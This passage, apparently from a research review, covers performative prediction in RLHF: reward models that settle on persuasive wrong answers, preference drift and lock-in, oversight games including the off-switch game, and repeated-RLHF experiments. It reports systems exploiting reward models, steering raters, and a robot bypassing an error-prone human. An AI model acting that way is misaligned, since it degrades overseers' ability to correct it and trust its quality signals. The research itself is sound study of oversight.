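Developers can't simply remove length from the signal, because people sometimes have good reasons to want a longer answer. The same paper reports that two methods of correcting for length more than doubled reward models' failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, where long and short answers can be equally correct. An older type of model favored wordy answers, while some newer ones overcorrected and penalized them.

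Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists other human biases that could influence ratings, including favoring whatever comes first or last and endorsing answers that match one's own views. Hiring more raters doesn't remove a bias they share, and it may not remove inconsistency either, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency is skewed in particular directions.

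The signal also depends on who does the rating. Chen and colleagues found that people differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, and that those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded it less. If a company recruits different raters, the stable signal can change even though the system hasn't.

### What developers would see

Suppose the loop has settled with the plain correct answer at 0.667 and the persuasive wrong one at 1.0. The developers have only the current model and the ratings it has influenced.

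The reward model's loss is low. The model scores each answer at its average rating, and no other model fits the data better. If ratings run from 0 to 1, an average of 1.0 means that every overseer gives the wrong answer full marks. The reward model then predicts each of those ratings perfectly, so the wrong answer is the easiest to predict.

The usual way of choosing a penalty, which is to pick the model with the smallest prediction error, would also favor the wrong ranking. With δ = 1, the correct answer scores higher, but both scores are only half of the average ratings, so developers would set δ back to 0.

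After ten rounds of retraining, the wrong answer's score is within 0.004 of its final value, and further rounds bring it closer. A team could correctly conclude from this that its reward model is stable, but stability doesn't show that the model has matured.

Overseers can become more satisfied when the system switches to a wrong answer. Suppose the system always gives the answer with the higher score, while developers keep collecting ratings for both. For the first two deployments it gives the correct answer, which overseers rate 0.66 and then 0.67. The next model switches to the wrong answer and gets 0.87, and ratings then climb toward 1. On a chart of user satisfaction, the switch looks like the biggest improvement so far, although true quality has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. If developers stop collecting ratings for the answer the system no longer gives, they lose the data that might have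 shown a change in its favor.

Agreement between overseers isn't good evidence of quality. As Yang and colleagues point out, raters can agree because they all rely on the same surface cues.

More elaborate tests of accuracy have the same limitation. A model is *multicalibrated* if its predictions match the average outcome both overall and within every group of cases a tester specifies. Perdomo constructs a model that comes as close as one likes to passing every such test that varies smoothly with the prediction, yet has the highest possible performative risk.

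In that construction, the actual approval rate is one point above the prediction when the prediction is 50 percent or lower, and one point below it otherwise. The model chooses at random between predicting 50 percent and slightly more. Its errors of plus one and minus one point cancel, so it seems accurate, but the verdicts are almost as unpredictable as coin flips and the average squared error is about 0.25. A model that always predicted 0 percent, or always 100 percent, would have an average squared error of 0.01. Perdomo writes that, from the data alone, the model would seem to have no influence and to be "just a great predictor".

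In a close parallel from medicine, a model's accuracy can improve after deployment because the model does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It reserves the treatment for those a model expects to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

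Suppose, for example, that half of the patients have each kind of tumor. With treatment, 70 percent of the slow group and 40 percent of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, the slow group does equally well, but only 20 percent of the fast group survive. Under the model's policy, overall survival falls from 55 to 45 percent, but the model gets better at distinguishing survivors from patients who died. The chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half, rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

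Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that in simple cases a rise in a model's accuracy can accompany benefit or harm, depending on whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one and on whether the model directs treatment to patients with good or bad prospects. A hospital therefore can't decide whether to keep the model by monitoring accuracy alone.

They also prove that if a model is well calibrated on data from both before and after its deployment, it hasn't changed the outcomes. The scores of 0.667 and 1.0 would fail this test, because uninfluenced overseers rated the answers 0.6 and 0.4. But developers can run the test only if they still have those ratings or can find overseers whom the system hasn't influenced.

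## What if overseers' preferences move with the system?

The results so far mostly assume that overseers' ratings don't depend on earlier systems. If overseers remember those systems, their idea of a good answer may shift a little each round. Several models include this kind of memory, and in some of them a small early advantage determines where the retraining loop ends up. The evidence is almost entirely proofs and simulations.

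### When people respond slowly

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let each round's data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the deployed model. In one version, a fraction κ of the data reflects the new model and the rest carries over:

$$d_t=(1-\kappa)\,d_{t-1}+\kappa\,D(\theta_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the data in round $t$. (Brown and colleagues write δ for κ.) In the earlier example with $q=0.4$ and $b=0.5$, the score halved its distance to 0.8 in each round. If κ is 0.2, the distance shrinks by only 10 percent per round. The score still ends at 0.8, but takes 44 rounds instead of 7 to cover 99 percent of the way. This kind of memory can also help the loop settle, much as retraining in half steps did. With $b=-1.5$, the loop settles at 0.16 if κ is below 0.8.

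Slow responses would mislead developers who try to measure their influence. Dividing one change in the scores by the previous change, as Hardt suggests, would give 0.9 here instead of the true 0.5. Developers who used that figure to work back to the stable signal would get 0.08 instead of 0.4. They would also struggle to measure how long overseers' memory lasts, because preference data usually don't record which systems a rater has used, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out.

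Other kinds of memory can keep the loop from settling. In a counterexample by Brown and colleagues, the new rating is 1 plus ε times the previous rating plus ε times the score. Retraining sets the score equal to the previous rating, so the two effects add up, and the loop converges only if ε is below 0.5. They prove more generally that retraining converges to a single *stable pair* if $\varepsilon(1+\beta/\gamma)$ is below 1. A stable pair is a model and a state of the population that leave each other unchanged. When β equals γ, the limit on ε is half the limit in the memoryless theorem.

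Developers could instead wait to retrain a model until people have adjusted to it. Brown and colleagues simulated this with three groups of loan applicants who heard about new models at different speeds. Retraining every third round took fewer retrainings to settle at two of the three strengths of response they tested, but retraining every round always settled sooner.

Standards also change for reasons unrelated to the system. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) add an outside influence that varies over time. The stable point then moves too, so they compare a developer's models with a sequence of stable points.

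### When preferences follow the model's output

Under Brown and colleagues' convergence condition, the starting point doesn't affect where the loop ends. In the model by Wei and colleagues, it can decide everything. Each round has four steps:

1. A user sees $K$ outputs drawn at random from the model, which produces output $x$ with probability $p_t(x)$.
2. The user picks one. Each output has a vector of features $\varphi(x)$ of length 1, which might describe its tone or topic, and the users' shared preferences are another vector, $w_t$. The reward $r_t(x)=w_t\cdot\varphi(x)$ is high when the two vectors point the same way. The chance of picking output $x_k$ is
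$$\frac{e^{\tau r_t(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\tau r_t(x_j)}}$$
where τ is the sharpness of choice. At τ = 0, users would pick at random.
3. Developers retrain the model on the picks, so that $p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$. The factor $H_t(x)$ is $K$ times the average chance that users pick $x$ over $K-1$ random rivals. If it exceeds 1, the output becomes more common.
4. Users' preferences move toward the average features of the new model's outputs, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$, at the drift rate κ:
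$$w_{t+1}=(1-\kappa)\,w_t+\kappa\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

(The paper writes β for κ.) True quality doesn't appear in any of these equations.

Suppose that a model writes in two styles, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and produces each half of the time. Let τ be 5 and κ be 0.5. Users see two answers at a time and start with preferences of 0.6 for the first style and 0.4 for the second. A user who sees one answer in each style picks the first style with probability $1/(1+e^{-5\times0.2})$, or 73 percent. Half of the pairs are mixed and a quarter contain only the first style, so the first style's share of the picks is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.62.

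The retrained model produces the first style 62 percent of the time, and the preference for it rises from 0.60 to 0.61. In the next round, users pick it in 75 percent of mixed pairs, and its share rises to 73 percent.

| Round | Share of first style | Preference for first style | Share if preferences never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 0.61 | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 0.67 | 72% |
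| 3 | 87% | 0.77 | 82% |
| 4 | 97% | 0.87 | 89% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.93 | 93% |

If the starting preferences are 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the second style takes over at the same speed. A style doesn't have to be better than the other to take over.

The last column shows that training on picked outputs narrows the model even if users never change. Preference drift speeds up the narrowing and can also change which style wins. Suppose users still start with preferences of 0.6 for the first style and 0.4 for the second, but only 20 percent of the model's answers are in the first style. With fixed preferences, the first style would eventually win. With κ = 0.5, users see so much of the second style that their preference for the first falls to 0.44 after one round. The first style's share goes to 27 percent, then 21, then 10, and the second style takes over although users liked it less at the start. With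 κ = 0.01, the first style overtakes the second in the fourth round. In this example, the winner depends on whether the model adapts to users faster than their preferences drift.

### What is proved about lock-in

Wei and colleagues prove that when developers train only on the outputs users pick, any one output can be an equilibrium on its own. If the model produces only that output, users can't pick anything else, and their preferences come to match its features. A mixture can also be an equilibrium if users like everything in it equally. In the example, an even split with preferences of 0.5 and 0.5 stays as it is, but any lean toward one style grows.

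They also prove that an output takes over if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the users' preferences. These conditions are much stricter than the example needs. With two styles, $K=2$ and τ = 5, the theorem applies only if the first style starts with more than 99.99 percent of the output. As $K$ grows without limit, the requirement falls to 87.5 percent. So the theorem shows that the loop can't escape once it is close to one of these end points, but it gives little information about which one a balanced start leads to.

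Takeover by a single output can fail if two outputs have the same features, because users then have no reason to pick one over the other. For oversight, this is a problem if users can't see the difference between a true answer and a false one. The loop would then give the true answer no advantage. (If developers mix in enough data that users didn't pick, there is only one equilibrium, as the section on fixed reference sets explains.)

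Wei and colleagues tested the model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures, the choice formula selected 5,000 of them, and the generator trained on the selection. With a starting preference entirely for airplanes, the share of airplane pictures rose from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate when the starting preference was entirely for them. A small language model that wrote news items showed the same pattern, with sports passing 90 percent within ten rounds.

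The users in these runs were simulated, with a classifier labeling each picture and the formula making the choices. The runs also provide little evidence about drift. With κ = 0.01, the starting preference still had 82 percent of the weight after 20 rounds, so airplanes took over mainly because users with a largely fixed preference for them chose the training data. When Wei and colleagues raised κ to 0.3, the takeover was slower, because the users' preferences at first moved toward the model's mixed output. With τ = 1, the classes stayed close to balanced throughout.

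All users in the model also share one preference vector. Wei and colleagues describe a version in which several groups drift separately, but leave open whether the groups would converge.

### Recommender systems

Research on recommender systems has modeled similar drift, usually with a fixed catalog of items instead of a model that learns to make new ones. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models people whose preferences move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. If a platform recommends the same item forever, a person's preferences converge to that item if they liked it even slightly at first, or to its opposite if they slightly disliked it.

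For example, suppose affinity runs from −1 to 1, and each recommendation makes the part of the preference vector that points along the item 50% larger, then rescales the vector to length 1. After ten recommendations of the same item, someone whose affinity starts at 0.1 reaches about 0.99, and someone who starts at −0.1 reaches about −0.99.

This makes it almost trivial to get high ratings, since the platform only has to find something a person mildly likes and keep recommending it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore suggest that the platform instead try to keep people's preferences close to where they started. If the catalog is varied enough, it can do this by recommending a random mix of items whose effects roughly cancel out. But it has to know the starting preferences, and each recommendation it makes to learn them also changes them.

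People may also resist the system's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) uses the idea from psychology that opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change, so users who cut back on recommended content can recover their original views. Wei and colleagues' equation doesn't return preferences to a baseline. With κ = 0.5, the starting preferences have only 3 percent of the weight after five rounds.

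Lock-in could occur even if the model had only a weak influence on users' preferences. Suppose that part of each user's preference stays fixed at 0.6 for the first style and 0.4 for the second, and the rest follows the model. If the model produces only the second style, users will prefer that style as long as more than a sixth of their preference follows the model.

### Lock-in without changing tastes

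Where a retraining loop ends up can depend on where it starts, even if people have no memory. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2021) gives an example in which the chance of a positive outcome follows an S-shaped curve, from 0 when the model predicts 0 to 1 when it predicts 1. Both ends are stable. If approval ratings followed this curve, a first prediction of 0.3 would lead to 0.38, then 0.54, then 0.76, and on toward 1. A first prediction of 0.2 would lead to 0.17, then 0.11, and on toward 0. The dividing line is at about 0.23. The curve is too steep in the middle to meet the condition that guarantees convergence to a single point.

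Lock-in can also happen when there is a right answer and people keep collecting evidence about it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people and one AI system estimating an unknown number. Each person takes noisy but unbiased measurements. The people and the AI learn from each other's beliefs, and each side treats the other as an independent source. But the AI's belief already contains the people's own evidence, so people count that evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their updated beliefs.

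Each trip around this circle multiplies the borrowed confidence by the number of people, times the AI's trust in each person, times each person's trust in the AI. If the product is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate. The measurements then never correct early errors, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough. Real groups may not reach even that level, because people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns without people's help.

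Qiu and colleagues simulated the feedback loop with 100 language-model agents, which gave their opinions on a political or social question to a supposed expert and got back a summary of the group's views. In one run, opinions that started in two camps were almost identical after 200 rounds. In logs of real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers found that the variety of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after new GPT versions came out and stayed lower. But variety rose over time in some cases, and a release can change who uses a chatbot and what for, so the logs are weak evidence that the model changed users' beliefs.

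### Whose standard should count?

If preferences change, it may be unclear whether a system has served people well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The system should never show them according to his original preferences but always show them according to his new ones, so no policy is best by both standards.

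Always using the original preferences doesn't solve this. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when developers collect his ratings, a system that serves those preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories and so keep him a believer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry to whole societies, where widely used systems tied to people's past preferences could slow changes in values.

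The difficulty depends on what overseers are judging. If they are checking whether a program works, the standard they are meant to apply doesn't change, and any drift from it is an error, even if every overseer drifts together. If they are judging tone or tact, there may be no fixed standard, and developers have to decide whether ratings from before or after people got used to chatbots should count.

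## Are stable points the equilibria that oversight games predict?

The theory so far describes overseers by a formula that turns the system's scores into ratings. Game theory treats them as people who choose their ratings for reasons, and predicts the outcome from each side's aims. If the game describes overseers' responses as they really are, a performatively stable model is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A researcher's game may assume different responses, so it may predict a different equilibrium. The support for this comes from proofs and examples with invented numbers. One set of laboratory experiments tested equilibrium predictions on people adapting to a machine, but those people were not rating anything.

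### How an oversight game works

An oversight game has at least two players, usually an AI system (or its developer) and a human overseer. Each player's payoff can depend on the other players' strategies as well as their own. The players may move at the same time, or one may move first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader moves first and chooses the move that is best for it, given how the follower will respond.

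Influence diagrams are a common way to draw such games. Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events, and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow into a square means that whoever makes that decision already knows what is at the arrow's other end. If the developer moves first and the overseer sees the move, an arrow runs from the developer's square to the overseer's. If they move at the same time, there is no arrow between the two squares.

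The best-known oversight game is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot doesn't know how much an action is worth to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. The human knows the action's value and, if the robot waits, either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot and the human receive the same payoff.

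Suppose the action has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the human blocks the action only when it is harmful, waiting is worth 7 on average, so the game predicts that the robot will wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never the worse choice, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

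This prediction depends on the diagram showing the human's choice as a decision (a square). If we make it a chance event (a circle) instead, the human allows the action with some fixed probability, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth 0.5 if that probability is 50 percent, and no probability makes it worth more than 1, so the robot has no reason to wait.

People who make mistakes fall between these cases. In one version of the game, the human allows an action of value $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/k})$, where a larger $k$ (β in the paper) means more mistakes. With $k=10$, the human allows the good action 73 percent of the time and the harmful one 12 percent of the time, and the robot's expected payoff from waiting is 4.4. With $k=100$, the human allows the good action 52 percent of the time and the harmful one 45 percent of the time. The expected payoff from waiting falls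 to 0.97, and the robot does slightly better by bypassing the human. The payoffs of the actions are the same in both cases, so the prediction changes only because the human responds differently.

In more recent games, the two sides often choose at the same time. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the system either acts or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees. The human can change the action only if the system asks and the human has chosen to oversee. If the game has a *potential*, two players who learn separately will reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. A potential is a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Every game in which both sides share the same payoff has one. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the system learned to ask near the lava, the overseer learned to step in there,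 and the system never entered it. However, software played the human's part, and a language model played it in a second test on tasks such as giving guests smart-lock access or executing trades.

### When a game has two equilibria

Even when both sides want the same thing, they can get stuck in the worse of two equilibria. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the operator on the floor can't see. The grasp is worth 430 to the operator if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken. The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance it is broken, so the grasp seems worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average, and the operator lets the robot go ahead.

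Now suppose the bracket is broken and the robot knows it. If the operator doesn't treat a request for oversight as a warning, they will still trust the robot after it asks. Asking costs 100 and changes nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall. Neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior.

There is also an equilibrium in which the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard, and so stops the grasp. Across all cases, this equilibrium is worth 96 more per decision on average. Which of the two equilibria the players reach depends on what the operator believes a request means, since the payoffs don't determine it. Tong partially analyzes repeated rounds, in which the operator can learn what a request means from accidents and earlier requests.

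Retraining loops can have the same problem. The S-shaped approval curve discussed earlier had stable points at both ends, and the loop's starting point determined which one it reached.

### Stable points as Nash equilibria

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, make the connection between stable points and equilibria exact with an "oracle game". One player publishes a forecast and is scored on how well the forecast matches the other player's report. The other player reports a probability and is scored on how well the report matches what happens after the forecast is published. The scores follow a proper scoring rule, under which an honest report has the best expected score.

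In a Nash equilibrium of this game, the forecast equals the report, and the report equals the outcome that the forecast brings about, so the forecast is stable. Conversely, every stable forecast gives a Nash equilibrium. In oversight, the reward model is the forecaster and the other player represents the overseers' ratings. Retraining amounts to the two players taking turns, each giving the best reply to the other's last move. If neither anticipates the next reply, play can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, where each move is the best reply to the other.

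If the forecaster moves first and takes the reply into account, the result is the performative optimum instead. In the earlier example of answers with sources, simultaneous moves lead to the stable prediction of 75 percent approval, while a developer who moves first chooses the optimal prediction of 83.3 percent.

Perdomo and colleagues had already made this second connection for strategic classification, where a bank's loan applicants adjust their details. The bank's performatively optimal model is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the bank as leader, and the applicants' payoffs determine the distribution map. Suppose an applicant wants a low predicted risk $\theta x$, where $x$ is a detail such as the number of open credit lines, and changing $x$ to $x'$ reduces the applicant's payoff by $(x'-x)^2/(2\varepsilon)$. The applicant's best reply is to lower $x$ by $\varepsilon\theta$. So the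 sensitivity $\varepsilon$, which the convergence theorem takes as given, follows from how easily applicants can change $x$.

Retraining generally does not reach the bank's Stackelberg equilibrium. But if ε is below γ/β, it converges to a model whose loss exceeds the equilibrium's by at most $2L_z\varepsilon(L_\theta+L_z\varepsilon)/\gamma$, where $L_z$ and $L_\theta$ bound how fast the loss changes with the data and with the model. The gap disappears as ε goes to zero. These results assume that applicants best-respond to each new model before the bank measures its loss.

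### Several developers

Overseers often use chatbots from more than one company, so one company's model can affect another's ratings. In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) split the slope of each developer's loss into two parts. $P$ measures how the loss changes with the developer's model if the data stay fixed, and $Q$ measures how it changes because the developer's own model moves the data.

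A set of models is stable when $P=0$ for every developer. Such a set is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which everyone's data stay fixed at their current state. In the real game, each developer also counts its own effect on the data, so a Nash equilibrium requires $P+Q=0$, where $Q$ is the term that ordinary retraining ignores.

We can see the difference by extending the example of answers with sources. Suppose that several companies' systems together influence overseers as strongly as the single system did, and that each company has an equal share of that influence. At the stable point every company predicts 75 percent approval, however many companies there are. The Nash equilibrium depends on the number:

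| Companies | Prediction at the stable point | Prediction at the Nash equilibrium | Actual approval at the Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 75% | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| 10 | 75% | 75.6% | 75.1% |

With ten companies, each has so little influence that it gains little by exaggerating. Oesterheld and colleagues have a similar result for prediction markets, where the forecast is close to a stable one if every trader is small. Competition removes most of the incentive to steer people, but the companies' combined influence on them is as strong as before, so approval doesn't return to the 70 percent that uninfluenced overseers gave.

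In this example, every company has a slightly lower loss at the Nash equilibrium than at the stable point. Narang and colleagues leave open how the two points compare in general with the best outcome for all developers together. The stable point is much easier to find, because the known methods for finding the Nash equilibrium need more restrictive conditions than retraining does.

### Why "Nash" can mean either point

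Anagnostides and colleagues match stable points with Nash equilibria and optimal points with Stackelberg equilibria, and they use the correspondence with Nash equilibria to prove that stable points can be hard to compute. Kehrenberg and colleagues instead match Nash equilibria with *optimal* points. Both can be right, because in a Nash equilibrium no player would gain by changing strategy while everything else stays fixed, and the papers hold different things fixed.

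| What stays fixed when the developer considers a change | The Nash equilibrium is | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The overseers' current ratings | a stable point | Anagnostides and colleagues; the oracle game of Oesterheld and colleagues |
| The overseers' rule for responding to any model | an optimal point, if there is one developer | Narang and colleagues; Kehrenberg and colleagues |

Narang and colleagues count only developers as players and put the overseers' reaction into the developers' losses, so with a single developer the Nash equilibrium is that developer's best choice. Kehrenberg and colleagues also count the people who respond as a player, but describe the equilibrium as one where nobody wants to move while the others' actions stay the same. That description is correct only if an "action" means the whole rule for responding. In the example, a developer who moves first predicts 83.3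 percent, and the ratings come out at 76.7 percent. If the ratings stayed at 76.7 percent whatever the developer predicted, the developer would do better to predict 76.7 percent.

### Effort or habit

Whether retraining ends where an oversight game predicts depends on why overseers respond to the system. Suppose an overseer sees the system's own score θ for an answer of true quality $q$ and then gives a rating $r$. The overseer wants to be accurate but finds it tiring to disagree, and so picks the rating that minimizes

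$$(r-q)^2+c\,(r-\theta)^2$$

where $c$ is the weight on the effort of disagreeing. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$r=\frac{q+c\,\theta}{1+c}$$

The developer wants the score to predict the rating, so the developer's best reply is $θ = r$. Both players' best replies hold together only at $θ = q$, so the game predicts that the score will end at the true quality, however much the overseer dislikes disagreeing. Retraining converges to the same point, since each round multiplies the distance to $q$ by $c/(1+c)$. A large $c$ only slows this down. At $c = 9$, covering 99 percent of the distance takes 44 rounds. The argument fails only if overseers copy the score every time, because then every score is stable.

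Another overseer rates by habit and replies $q+b\theta$, as in Hardt's formula. Retraining then settles at $q/(1-b)$. The table shows both loops for $q=0.4$, $c=1$ and $b=0.5$, starting from a score of 0.6:

| Retraining rounds | Score with the effort-saving overseer | Score with the habitual overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.425 | 0.775 |
| in the limit | 0.4 | 0.8 |

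In both loops, raising the score by one point raises the rating by half a point, so a developer who estimates influence by dividing one change in the score by the previous change would get 0.5 for both. Hardt's correction, which multiplies the stable score by $1-b$, gives the correct 0.4 for the habitual overseer. For the effort-saving overseer it gives 0.2, half the true quality, although the uncorrected score was already right. The developer therefore has to know which kind of overseer is giving the ratings before correcting for influence.

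The habitual overseer's behavior is consistent with game theory. Someone who wants to minimize $(r-q-b\theta)^2$ would behave the same way, and the score of 0.8 is the Nash equilibrium of that game. Any stable point is an equilibrium of some game in this sense. Whether it is the equilibrium a researcher predicts depends on whether overseers respond as the payoffs in the researcher's game imply, and only some of them may. If a quarter of the overseers are habitual and the rest save effort, the score settles at 0.5.

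The overseer and the researcher also have to mean the same thing by accuracy. If a persuasive answer leads the effort-saving overseer to believe its quality is 0.7, retraining settles at 0.7.

The developer's objective has to match as well. Retraining minimizes prediction error, but a researcher might reasonably assume that a company wants high ratings. If scores ran from 0 to 1 and such a company chose the score first, it would choose 1, and the effort-saving overseer would reply with 0.7. The game's equilibrium score would then be 1, while retraining on prediction error would still end at 0.4. The stable point and the equilibrium agree if overseers respond as the game's payoffs imply and the training loss matches the developer's payoff.

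The experiments on people described earlier give mixed support for the effort model. In the greenhouse gas study by Beck and colleagues, having to type in corrections made participants reject fewer figures, as the model predicts. But the model also predicts that a bonus for accuracy should have an effect, and it had none. Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up the classifier's bias in answers they gave before seeing its answer on that trial. They had nothing to disagree with yet, so saving effort can't explain the shift.

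### Who moves first

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order of play depends on how often each side updates, with the slower side leading. The faster side has time to settle on its best reply between the slower side's updates, so the slower side does best to choose each move with that reply in mind.

If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt their emails to it, and its owner leads. If the owner retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because their results depend on the filter after it has reacted to them. Zrnic and colleagues cite a report that ride-hailing drivers took advantage of a pricing algorithm's reactions by occasionally logging off together, waiting for it to raise fares, and logging back on.

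Some evidence suggests that people's behavior follows these predictions. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had people move a mouse or a finger on a touchscreen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on a hidden machine with its own goal. In the first experiment, 20 people played against a machine that adjusted at seven different speeds. When the machine was slow, play ended near the Nash equilibrium. When it was fast, play ended near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader, and people did better.

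For chatbots, developers are probably the slower side. A company may keep a model in use for weeks or months, while participants in the faces experiment shifted within a few hundred trials. This puts developers in a position to lead, but ordinary retraining doesn't use that position. It fits the latest ratings as if they would stay the same, so it reaches a stable point rather than the Stackelberg equilibrium. The RLHF step that trains the system doesn't change this, because it maximizes the scores of a reward model that stays fixed during the round.

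A developer can still end up leading without meaning to. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a search over training methods favors methods that find optimal forecasts, if it judges each method by the score its forecasts earn once they have had their effect. An A/B test that keeps whichever version of a chatbot gets the better ratings works in a similar way, since some of those ratings may reflect how each version has changed its users. (Whether developers should train a system to anticipate its effect on purpose is a question for a later section.)

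If a company retrains continuously on its users' ratings, the users may adapt more slowly than the model, and a group of them can then lead by anticipating how the model will respond. Suppose a fifth of the raters think an answer deserves 0.6 and the rest think it deserves 0.4. If everyone rates honestly, the average is 0.44. If the smaller group expects the model to follow the average, it can rate the answer 1 and raise the average to 0.52, closer to the 0.6 it prefers.

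The developer sometimes does better by following. Zrnic and colleagues proved that in one standard setting, where people can change their features but not their true outcomes, both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the people lead. This result doesn't carry over directly to oversight, because raters supply the outcomes themselves.

Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment shows how a machine could benefit from leading. The machine tried slightly different rules for responding to people's moves, measured its own loss under each, and adjusted its rule to reduce that loss. Over ten rounds of adjustment, play by another 20 people moved toward the machine's best outcome, leaving them worse off, although they still responded almost optimally to the bar on their screens. These people had an explicit goal that they could see throughout. Overseers who judge long answers have no such display, so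 the experiment doesn't show how closely their ratings would follow a game's predictions.

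## What happens in experiments that retrain repeatedly on feedback?

In simulations, repeated retraining tends to level off after a few rounds, though the resulting system isn't always good. In companies' published accounts of their own products, staff usually changed the training before the loop could settle. None of these simulations or accounts included a direct test of whether a model was performatively stable, so the evidence of settling is indirect, such as a reward that stops rising.

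### A judge that never changes

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic experiment on repeated RLHF. A language model with 410 million parameters answered prompts from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for testing RLHF. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human overseers, comparing pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. The researchers fitted a much smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, to these comparisons and trained the language model against it. They ran four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds. Because the fixed model's scores defined the true reward, they could measure the gap between learned and true reward, which nobody can do directly with human overseers.

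In the first round, true reward collapsed when training took the system too far from its starting point, and it was negative past a KL divergence of about 200. KL divergence here is the average logarithm of how much likelier the system's answers had become than at the start. By the fourth round, true reward stayed positive even at that distance, and learned and true reward had moved closer together. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between learned and true reward remained after the fourth whatever the design.

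The researchers also varied what they carried over between rounds. Pooling all the comparisons worked best. Combining old and new reward models was little better than using only the newest one, although with the larger reward models some combinations did nearly as well as pooling.

Restarting from the base model in every round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued training the previous round's system, it began exploiting the reward model again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had made its answers so similar that further training had little to select from. Starting partway between the old and new systems helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. With continued training, an early mistake can persist even when the reward model improves. Restarting discards such mistakes along with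 any gains the last system had made.

Wolf and colleagues point out that the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't guarantee that these rounds approach a stable reward model at a fixed rate, because the theorem's sensitivity condition generally fails. Training against a slightly different reward model can produce a very different system.

In the researchers' training formula, the reward for an answer is its score minus a penalty weight times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current and starting probabilities. A system that maximizes this reward multiplies the starting odds of one answer over another by $e^{\text{lead}/\text{weight}}$, where the lead is the difference between their scores. With the researchers' weight of 0.0001, a lead of 0.001 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If refitting turned that lead into an equal deficit, this system would switch almost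 entirely from one answer to the other. The effect is smaller in practice because real training stops far short of maximizing the reward. With a weight of 0.01, the same lead would multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

The judge never changed, so the results support retraining as a remedy for a reward model that has seen too few answers like the current ones, but they can't show whether retraining helps when overseers' standards change.

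### When a flaw comes with good answers

Even when the judge stays the same, new comparisons can reinforce a flaw that tends to appear in good answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing "can you". Some were good but included the word "AI" whether or not it was relevant, and the others were poor and left it out. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

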